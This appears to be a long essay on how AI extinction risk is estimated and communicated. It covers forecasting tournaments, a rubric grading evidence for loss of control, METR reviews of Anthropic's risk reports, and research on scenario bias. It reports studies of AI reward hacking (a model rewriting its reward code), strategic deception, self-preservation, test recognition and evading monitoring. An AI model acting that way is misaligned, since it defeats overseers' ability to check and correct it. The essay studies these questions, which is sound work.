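A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur. Scientists can then use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach far more tenuous, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of such AI. Carlsmith chose the probability of each of his six premises by judgement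 rather than deriving it from a theory, so his overall probability has no firmer basis than those judgements.

Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI depend on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Among the experts, a quarter gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers rewarded participants for persuading others.

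The forecasters' written reasons were much like anyone else's speculation. One idea was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run better. Another was that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecasters had no special knowledge to draw on.

### Can a track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't justify trusting an estimate of a rare risk that the forecaster can't explain, because nobody can detect a habit of exaggerating such risks from the record. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event. The first reports it, and the second does too but never gives an answer below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show from the scores that the first is better,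 or a trillion under another common scoring rule.

These numbers are enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, and almost all the questions are about fairly common events, where both would give the true probability. If they answered the same questions, and every question was about an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough. A simpler check is to count how many of the events happen. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters should expect about three to happen, and the chance that none do is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

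So if researchers asked someone about enough rare risks, they could tell whether that person exaggerates them. But they still couldn't show that skill at predicting bank failures and volcanic eruptions carries over to superintelligence, again because of the lack of similar past cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some scoring rules give an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to choose the higher end of their range. But as they say in a footnote, these rules reward people for reporting the average of their range. Someone torn equally between 0.01% and 1% should answer about 0.5%, which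 isn't an exaggeration because the average is the right figure to use when making a decision.

They don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They consider this fair because the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict freedom.

### Uncertainty in both directions

The same essay says that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented that if the forecasts are so unreliable, nobody can be confident in that claim either. This is a good objection, because evidence about how a law would change the chance of extinction is at least as scarce as evidence about the chance itself. In other cases, we can sometimes know that a measure reduces a risk without knowing how large the risk is, as with smoke alarms and house fires.

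Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible. One reader replied that the policies should also do good if the risk is high. A duty to report serious AI accidents probably passes both tests, but a ban on advanced AI fails the first and doing nothing fails the second. So governments still have to judge how likely the danger is when they make the most disputed choices.

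*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out the two authors' own view of the future at greater length. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually as people and organisations learned to use them. The authors want governments to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their view is also a prediction about an unprecedented technology, and it relies on past cases they chose. They can reply that they use those cases to draw general lessons, not to calculate a probability. But a general lesson can also be wrong, and the mistake is harder to notice than a wrong probability.

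Forecasters defend giving probabilities because numbers make beliefs easier to compare and check. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. They also say there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the power grid for a day, and that such an attack would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These answers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. If they had said only that extinction was very unlikely and that a big cyberattack would worry them, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

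Probabilities also let people see whose expectations about AI keep turning out wrong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. During the same weeks, some commentators wrote that it wouldn't happen. But that question was settled within months, and a good record on such questions is only weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction.

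Another commenter under the essay argued that policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't show. We can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, and then estimate how much a defence would reduce it. There is no such starting point for AI, because people create the risk and companies already try to make their systems controllable so that customers will buy them.

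Narayanan and Kapoor argue convincingly that a government shouldn't impose a costly rule based only on a probability estimate. Their claim that such estimates are no use in a policy debate is less convincing, because a forecaster who writes "3%, and this is mostly a guess" tells readers more than one who writes that the risk is "serious".

### What an author can write instead

An author who leaves out the probability still has to tell readers how seriously to take the claim, and can do so by stating how good the evidence is and whether experts agree. Two estimates of 3% can deserve very different treatment if one comes from good evidence and the other from a hunch, or if experts agree about one and not the other.

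An author assessing the claim that future AI systems will deceive their developers could write that several experiments have produced deception, but that in most of them the researchers gave the model a goal or a strong hint. The author could add that unprompted deception in ordinary use would be much stronger evidence. Readers would then know what researchers have found, why it might not apply elsewhere, and which future discovery should worry them more.

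Narayanan and Kapoor also encourage authors to forecast nearer events. But the events that are easiest to check may not matter much. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. They agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They prefer forecasts of real effects, such as changes in employment or military spending on AI.

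### A rubric for loss of control

In a paper from October 2026, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, grade the evidence systematically. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape its developers' control. Three of the authors scored each study on three questions:

- Does the test measure the property it is supposed to measure? A model that recognises a safety test may only have memorised it.
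- Does the test cover the whole property, or only one part?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Each of the three answers was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", as decided by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, if at least two answers were "reasonable", the study made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the result supported the property or counted against it. If at least two were "proceed with caution", the verdict was "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

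For example, one 2024 study trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. Some models then rewrote the code that calculated their reward, which nobody had trained them to do. It happened less than 1% of the time, but further training didn't eliminate it. Because the training was artificial, the study received "caution" on all three questions, and so it made reward hacking "weakly plausible".

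The paper then combined the studies of each property and checked how the verdicts would change with stricter or more generous scoring.

| Property | Studies | Verdict | Strict scoring | Generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (carrying out plans without help) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
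| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only looks right in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how it is scored) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
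| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

They judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this rates the evidence and isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean loss of control is unlikely.

The main advantage of this method is that a critic can disagree with one score, change it and see whether the verdict changes. Someone who disagrees with a forecaster's 3% usually has nothing so specific to dispute. The paper also discloses that AI models were used to look for weaknesses in the studies, though not to assign scores. All three raters could see the same AI comments, so their scores weren't completely independent.

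Still, the labels hide some important differences. Strategic deception, with seven studies, gets the same verdict as goal misgeneralisation, which has only one, and the authors doubt that study measured the right thing. The verdicts differ only under stricter or more generous scoring.

The rules can also produce odd results. Stricter scoring makes the verdict on situational awareness more confident, moving it from "weakly" to "highly" implausible, presumably because it removes the weak studies on one side and leaves only the one strong study on the other.

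A deeper problem is that the rubric gives a model's successes and failures the same weight. If a model can do something today, later models probably can too, but a failure today is weak evidence about what later models can do. The only study rated "highly" under the rubric found that the models it tested mostly failed at situational awareness, and the rubric counts this as evidence against the claim that near-future AI will have it. The verdict this supports looks the most out of date, because the paper covers only systems released up to mid-2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had already noted that models were more often telling tests apart from real use.

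It is also unclear how the eight verdicts lead to the overall one. Uuk and colleagues say the theories they draw on treat these properties as necessary for loss of control. If situational awareness is necessary and current models probably lack it, then current models probably can't escape control, however good they are at deception. But the overall verdict matches the verdicts on the best-supported properties instead of the one on the weakest. Uuk and colleagues correctly say that nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. An analyst using probabilities would have had to address this, because a combination of properties can't be more likely than the least likely of them.

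### How far each claim is from the evidence

A rubric like this grades studies of existing systems, so it can't grade the steps between a deceptive chatbot and the end of humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concentrate on those steps in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, another paper from the same month, and also decline to estimate a probability.

Some analysts who decline to give probabilities sort claims into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes. One observed mechanism is that AI systems can use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A plausible extrapolation is that such systems will one day run essential services, and that a failure in one could spread to others. The existential claim is that humanity could never recover from such a failure. Evidence for the first claim doesn't automatically support the other two, so an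 author should give separate reasons for each.

They also distinguish three permanent outcomes: everyone dies, civilisation collapses beyond repair, or people permanently lose their influence over the future. An argument for extinction has to explain why nobody managed to intervene and no group of survivors recovered. Financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't be enough.

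Permanent loss of influence needs a different explanation, because it could happen without a disaster. People might hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as

P(permanent outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(permanent outcome without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes if a catastrophe occurs. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and Q is 95%. The first part is then 0.5%. If there is also a 1% chance of gradually losing control for good, the total is 1.5%, and two-thirds of it comes from futures with no catastrophe at all. An author who described only pandemics and power failures would have missed most of the risk.

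The paper sensibly suggests that researchers measure narrower things, such as how often people notice a specific dangerous behaviour while they can still stop it. Some of its other mathematics is less useful. For example, it defines a "capability–control gap" as the power of AI systems minus society's ability to control them, though neither has a scale. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that this is only shorthand, but a formula that nobody can calculate can seem as falsely precise as an invented percentage.

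### Agreeing with a verdict but not with the argument

AI companies now publish arguments that their systems are safe enough, and these arguments also grade risks in words. Reviewers need a way to say that a company's conclusion is probably right but its reasons are poor.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) into eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. Four narrower claims support this one, two using the term "unlikely" and two using "somewhat unlikely".

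Grading four pieces of evidence as "moderate" doesn't show how strong they are together, because that depends on whether they are independent. Suppose you start with even odds that a model is dangerous, and a safe model is three times as likely as a dangerous one to pass each of four tests. Passing one test leaves a 25% chance of danger. If the tests are independent, passing all four leaves odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. But if the model can recognise tests and behave well in them, it might pass all four for the same reason, and the true figure could be much closer to 25%.

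The report's overall rating for this danger was "low". It had been "very low" in the previous report, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, published a review of this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, kept several judgements separate:

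- Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low.
- Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.
- They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.
- Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

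The second judgement helps readers estimate how long the first will hold. If the risk is low because the models are weak, the first judgement will be out of date once Anthropic builds stronger ones, whereas successful training would give some reason to hope that the next models would be safe too. A probability alone would not have shown why the risk was low.

The third judgement shows how little Anthropic's own conclusion should change readers' minds. Suppose a company's methods produce a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk is low, but also 70% of the time when it is high. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the risk was high should still think there is about a 16% chance after seeing a "low" rating.

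Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed another part of Anthropic's previous report, which claimed a very low risk of catastrophe from models automating research. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion, but wrote that they would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. They criticised its small staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They agreed because of other evidence, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

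The weakness of writing in layers is that a hurried reader might remember only that METR agreed with Anthropic both times. This gives authors a good reason to put the main doubt in the same sentence as the verdict. METR did this in November in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In the first sentence of the summary, METR agrees that the risk was low and adds that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

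### When readers can't see the evidence

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal report, while the public could read only an edited version. Anthropic could have removed parts of their review or blocked it. It did neither, and the reviewers said its comments led only to minor changes and none to their conclusions.

In November, alongside its review, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Readers had to take more on trust this time because, according to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible safety reason, and it also suits the company commercially.

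Omitting evidence can change the impression a report makes even if every published sentence is true. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report said about how much AI had sped up research. The public version said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with this evidence but omitted the uncertainty about whether the speed-up had reached two.

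In such cases, readers can at least ask for an account of what is missing. METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything important, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore trust some of its work more than the rest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

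But METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence in November had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore had to trust its judgement as well as its honesty. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks readers should have to trust only its honesty. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to publish enough evidence for outside scientists to reach their own conclusions. This would also let companies copy each other's safety methods and help everyone see which evaluators do good work. Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's report on an incident at the AI company Hugging Face explained its methods but didn't include the prompts or code it had used.

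Cotra also warns against rushing to have outsiders "verify" companies' safety claims. Most of those claims are too vague to prove or disprove, so evaluators should produce new evidence instead.

Readers can also look for admissions that embarrass their author. Anthropic disclosed that one of its filters against misuse in chemistry and biology had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, covers other admissions, including that unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to look good would have left these out. But the admissions don't prove that Anthropic disclosed everything, since a company could admit minor failures and keep quiet about worse ones.

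An evaluator's independence matters most when its evidence is secret. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff and only as much authority over Anthropic as the company chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw.

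METR's criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced METR. However, they are weaker evidence if Anthropic can block a review, because readers see only the reviews it allows. If Anthropic had used its veto in October, the public might never have known the review existed.

### The charge of ideology

Readers who can't check the evidence have to judge the people behind it, and some critics distrust the whole field. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber in which stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment. They recommend a paper by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton on how the community's research and social life support each other. The strongest version of this charge is that writing about existential risk works as an ideology that holds a movement together and directs money and policy, and would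 do so whatever the evidence showed.

One argument that fits that description is that even a minute chance of extinction outweighs every other problem, because extinction would prevent an astronomical number of future lives. By this reasoning, no discovery could make the risk small enough to ignore. Narayanan and Kapoor compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal happiness is reason enough to believe in God. But most arguments about AI risk don't depend on it. Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, for example, would alarm someone who cared only about people alive today.

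The social origins of a belief also don't show that it is false. AI companies and their investors have an interest in believing that the risk is small, but pointing this out doesn't refute them. It is fairer to ask whether people in the field publish results that don't suit them. Three of the six people who wrote the October rubric work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, yet the six found only weak evidence for most of the dangerous properties, and evidence against one.

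The 2022 tournament, in which months of argument changed few minds, may be the best support for the charge. But it counts against both sides, because the sceptical superforecasters hardly changed their views either.

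## Whether detail makes a scenario more informative or only more convincing

Carlsmith's readers can see that every extra premise lowers his overall probability. Extra details also lower the probability of a scenario such as *AI 2027*, but readers of a story don't see the probabilities listed, and the details may even make the story seem more likely.

Suppose a scenario contains ten details, each with an 80% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In a good scenario they usually aren't independent, because one development leads to another. Imagine that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each detail has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each detail still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now

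0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 31%.

If the ten details always came true together or not at all, the figure would be 80%. That is the maximum, because a story can't be more likely than its least likely part. The figure can also fall below 11% if some details make others less likely. For example, if a government takes over its AI companies in chapter two, a price war between them in chapter five becomes less likely.

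### Adding a cause

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it among 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. Their geometric mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. But an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone, because every future with both events includes a suspension.

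Students made the same mistake. In a sample of 245, half estimated a 2.2% chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated a 3.1% chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood.

An added detail can be especially persuasive when it supplies a motive. In another experiment, students read about a secretive importer, "Mr. P.", and ranked what a police investigation might conclude about him. When the statement about a killing gave no motive, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When it included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a cause or motive tends to have this effect if it explains the event, seems fairly likely itself and isn't something readers would have thought of immediately. Skilled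 scenario writers try to supply such causes.

To check whether people only misunderstand the word "probability", the researchers offered students a bet that didn't mention it. They would roll a die with four green and two red faces 20 times, and pay $25 if the student's chosen sequence turned up. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

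A better defence of the Istanbul forecasters is that they learned something from the detail about Poland. The other group may not have thought of an invasion, so its average of 0.14% may have been too low. The experiment can't rule this out, because the two averages show that at least one group was wrong but not which one. Tversky and Kahneman also warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't show how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

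### Imagining an outcome

That defence is harder to make when people receive no new information. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than the others did, although they had learned nothing about the race from the exercise.

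In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record of wins and losses.

Imagining a scenario can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found that householders who pictured themselves using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as those who only heard about its benefits.

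These experiments are old, but many others have found the same pattern. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and concluded that doing so makes them more confident that it is true. He thinks this happens because people temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. Readers of a scenario do much the same while they read. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) say that people pervasively overestimate how likely hypothetical outcomes are, and that merely naming an outcome can cause this.

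This is good support for the general effect. It isn't a repeat of the Istanbul experiment, so we shouldn't assume that a detailed story typically triples an expert's estimate.

### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether experts avoid this problem when they consider many futures, and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had political experts work through a wide range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy, much as consultants do with business clients.

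The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results on Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After the experts had pictured how each outcome might come about, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average total for Canada was 158%.

Dividing every answer by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the distortion. Suppose an expert begins by giving 70% to Canada staying together and 10% to each of three kinds of break-up. After the exercise, the expert gives 80% to staying together and 26% to each break-up, a total of 158%. Rescaling turns these into about 51% and 16%. The total probability of a break-up has risen from 30% to 49%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

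The experts also became less accurate, because they had raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the impossible totals, because the exercise covered only two subjects and the outcome in Canada might easily have been different. Quebec's voters rejected independence by about one percentage point in 1995. If they had accepted it, the experts' higher probabilities might have looked like good forecasts.

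Tetlock calls experts who draw on many ideas "foxes" and experts who rely on one big theory "hedgehogs". Foxes usually make better forecasts, but foxes who specialised in the topic were the most likely to overestimate the probability of detailed scenarios. Hedgehogs dismissed unusual possibilities and kept their probabilities consistent. Open-mindedness therefore doesn't protect forecasters from being misled by a good story, and may make them more susceptible.

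### Yudkowsky's warning

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied the conjunction fallacy to writing about disasters. He suggested that people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnology attack by China than for a defence against nanotechnology attacks by anyone. The attack by China is easier to picture, but the general defence would protect against more attacks.

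Detail can also make people feel too safe. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says a danger isn't worth worrying about because of A, B, C, D and E, even though the failure of any one could be fatal. If each has a 90% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 59%. A plan for controlling AI that depends on a treaty, reliable inspections and three technical successes has the same weakness, however carefully its author describes each part.

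Yudkowsky and Soares warn that the story of Sable is only one possible future, but the warning may not do much to stop readers from overrating the story. Carroll's students knew they were imagining a result because an experimenter had told them to, and imagining it still changed their predictions.

### What readers can learn from one story

A scenario's author can reply that the low probability of the whole story doesn't matter, because the story is a sample from many possible futures and not a claim that this one will happen. Each of the about 635 billion possible hands of 13 cards is equally improbable, but someone who has never seen a card game can learn a lot by looking at one hand. The real future will also be full of details that nobody would have thought likely.

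This is a good reply, but it assumes that the scenario was picked at random. Authors choose their scenarios, often because they are important or dramatic, and a reader who sees only those will get the wrong idea of what is likely. Even a scenario picked at random can't show how often something happens, because it is only one case.

Writing in detail also exposes contradictions, as the *AI 2027* team found when they couldn't make their happier ending plausible. But this mostly helps the writer, who has to solve the problem. Readers see a finished story in which everything fits, so they benefit only if the author also reports what didn't fit.

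The best argument for detail is that vague claims are hard to check and not much use. Tversky and Kahneman themselves note that a forecast of inflation between 6 and 9% can be more valuable than one of 3 to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to be right. They suggest judging a statement by how informative it would be if true, multiplied by its probability. By this standard, an author should add a detail if it tells readers enough to make up for making the scenario less likely. The year in which AIs take over most programming is probably worth including, since people can check it and prepare for it. The name of a fictional company's chief scientist probably tells readers too little, though it may do more to make the story feel real.

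Some analysts accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is possible, but object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. This is partly because a story favours outcomes reached through a series of likely steps. For example, a careful plan's success can make a good story even if the plan could also fail in many small ways that don't.

### Branches and odds

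One remedy is to write a scenario with several branches, but the evidence for it is mixed. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that people who explained two different outcomes were less biased than people who explained only one, as long as the second was plausible. But Tetlock's experts considered many outcomes and overestimated the likelihood of all of them.

The largest relevant experiment is encouraging but not conclusive. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to receive scenario training, probability training or no training before they forecast real political events. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to consider more futures, but also to avoid incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to use reference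 classes and average several estimates.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. Someone who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Over the first year's 85 questions, people with scenario training did better than people with no training, and people with probability training did best. The gains were small. Among forecasters who worked alone, the average score in a question's first week was 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. It is also unclear how much of the scenario group's gain came from imagining more futures and how much came from the warning about totals.

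It helps to put a probability on each branch of a scenario, because the probabilities must add up to 100% and the author can't raise one without lowering another. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach that combines several alternative futures with numerical forecasts in this way. The branches should include "something else", because people who have read a few vivid stories find it hard to keep other possibilities in mind.

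The wording of the question matters too. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave the combination a higher figure. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated the percentage of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and to 11% with both changes.

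Authors can borrow both methods. To judge how likely it is that the United States and China will sign an AI treaty after a serious accident, they can imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include a serious accident, how many include a treaty, and how many include both. The last number can't be larger than either of the others, and most people will notice if it is.

### Separating the storytellers from the underwriters

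A more ambitious remedy is to have one group invent the scenarios and another estimate their probabilities. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI catastrophes, with the estimates made by insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks.

The idea comes from a US government exercise on terrorism insurance. Insurers have to suppose that a car bomb explodes on a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. It releases 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, and a light wind carries the material about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers then estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care.

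No such attack has ever happened, but the detail is informative here because nobody could estimate the losses from "a terrorist attack" without knowing the place, the material and the wind.

The proposed process for AI has six steps:

1. An agency writes a detailed account of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have really happened.
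4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the account and the estimates.
6. It writes another account and repeats the process.

If a type of disaster happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ each time, it adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss. For example, a 1-in-500 yearly chance of losing $50 billion adds $100 million a year. Analysts who have never imagined that disaster will leave out the $100 million, so Carpenter and colleagues conclude that such analysts will tend to underestimate the total.

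A detailed scenario can also show where someone could intervene, even if estimates of its probability are wrong. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it in New York subway cars. Security agencies could respond by watching for suspicious requests to the AI or by checking laboratories for the ingredients.

The proposal's weak point is the probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate how much the bomb would cost, not how likely it is, so it is a precedent for only half of the plan. Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriters who didn't write a story can approach it sceptically and give it a low probability. They might, but the Istanbul forecasters hadn't written the story about Poland either, and its added detail still raised their estimates. Carpenter and colleagues' paper presents a mathematical model and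 no experiment, and the model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero. If vivid stories also push underwriters' probabilities upwards, those errors won't cancel out.

Underwriters would also have to decide which details to take literally. The chance of a bomb going off on exactly that corner at exactly that time is almost zero, so they would need to estimate the probability of similar attacks. That estimate depends on what counts as similar. Carpenter and colleagues recognise the question of how much detail is enough, and acknowledge that storytellers may favour dramatic events or ones that resemble past disasters. They also note that a hostile AI might deliberately choose an attack that nobody had described.

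One easy improvement would be to ask the underwriters to estimate the probability of the outcome before and after reading the story. The difference would show how much the story changed their estimates, but not whether the new estimates were more accurate.

### A test that could settle it

Researchers could answer that question with an experiment like the one by Mellers and colleagues. They would choose a few hundred questions about AI that will have clear answers within a year and commission two equally detailed stories for each, one in which the event happens and one in which it doesn't. They would then randomly assign forecasters to read one of the stories, both stories with odds attached, a plain list of the same facts and causes, or nothing.

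The plain list is needed to separate the effect of the information in a story from the effect of telling it as a story. The opposing stories are needed because, if every story predicted rapid progress and progress happened to be rapid, readers who simply believed the story would seem better informed.

Suppose people who read no story give an event a 30% chance, those who read a story in which it happens give it 45%, and those who read a story in which it doesn't happen give it 15%. The two groups of readers still average 30%, but their forecasts are worse on average. If the event happens, the Brier score, where higher is worse, is 0.98 for people who read no story. It is 0.605 for the first group of readers and 1.445 for the second, an average of 1.025. If the event doesn't happen, the stories also raise the average score by 0.045.

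If detail is informative, stories that turn out to be true should change readers' estimates more than false ones do. If readers answered 55% and 25%, their average score when the event happens would be 0.765, clearly better than if they had read nothing. If people who read the plain list did just as well, the improvement would come from the facts and causes, and authors could leave out the plot.

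## Whether admitting uncertainty costs an author readers' trust

Authors who put odds on their scenarios, or admit that their evidence is weak, may worry that readers will stop listening to them. Many scientists share this worry. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine warned that people generally dislike uncertainty and may attribute it to poor science. Researchers have tested this in many experiments, mostly on subjects such as unemployment, vaccines and sport.

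Trust in a figure is different from trust in its source. Suppose a report says that 1,484,000 people in the UK are unemployed, then adds that the true number could be anywhere from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A sensible reader becomes slightly less sure of the first figure, which is the purpose of giving the range. This hurts the author only if the reader also decides that the people who produced the figure are incompetent or dishonest.

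### Ranges and vague warnings

The unemployment figures come from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), in which van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues describe five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, while others also saw either a range or a sentence saying there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

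On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no warning, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Average trust in the report's writers was 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, respectively.

The table combines the first four experiments. Each effect is the difference from the group that saw no warning, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

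| What readers saw | Doubt about the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate and range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
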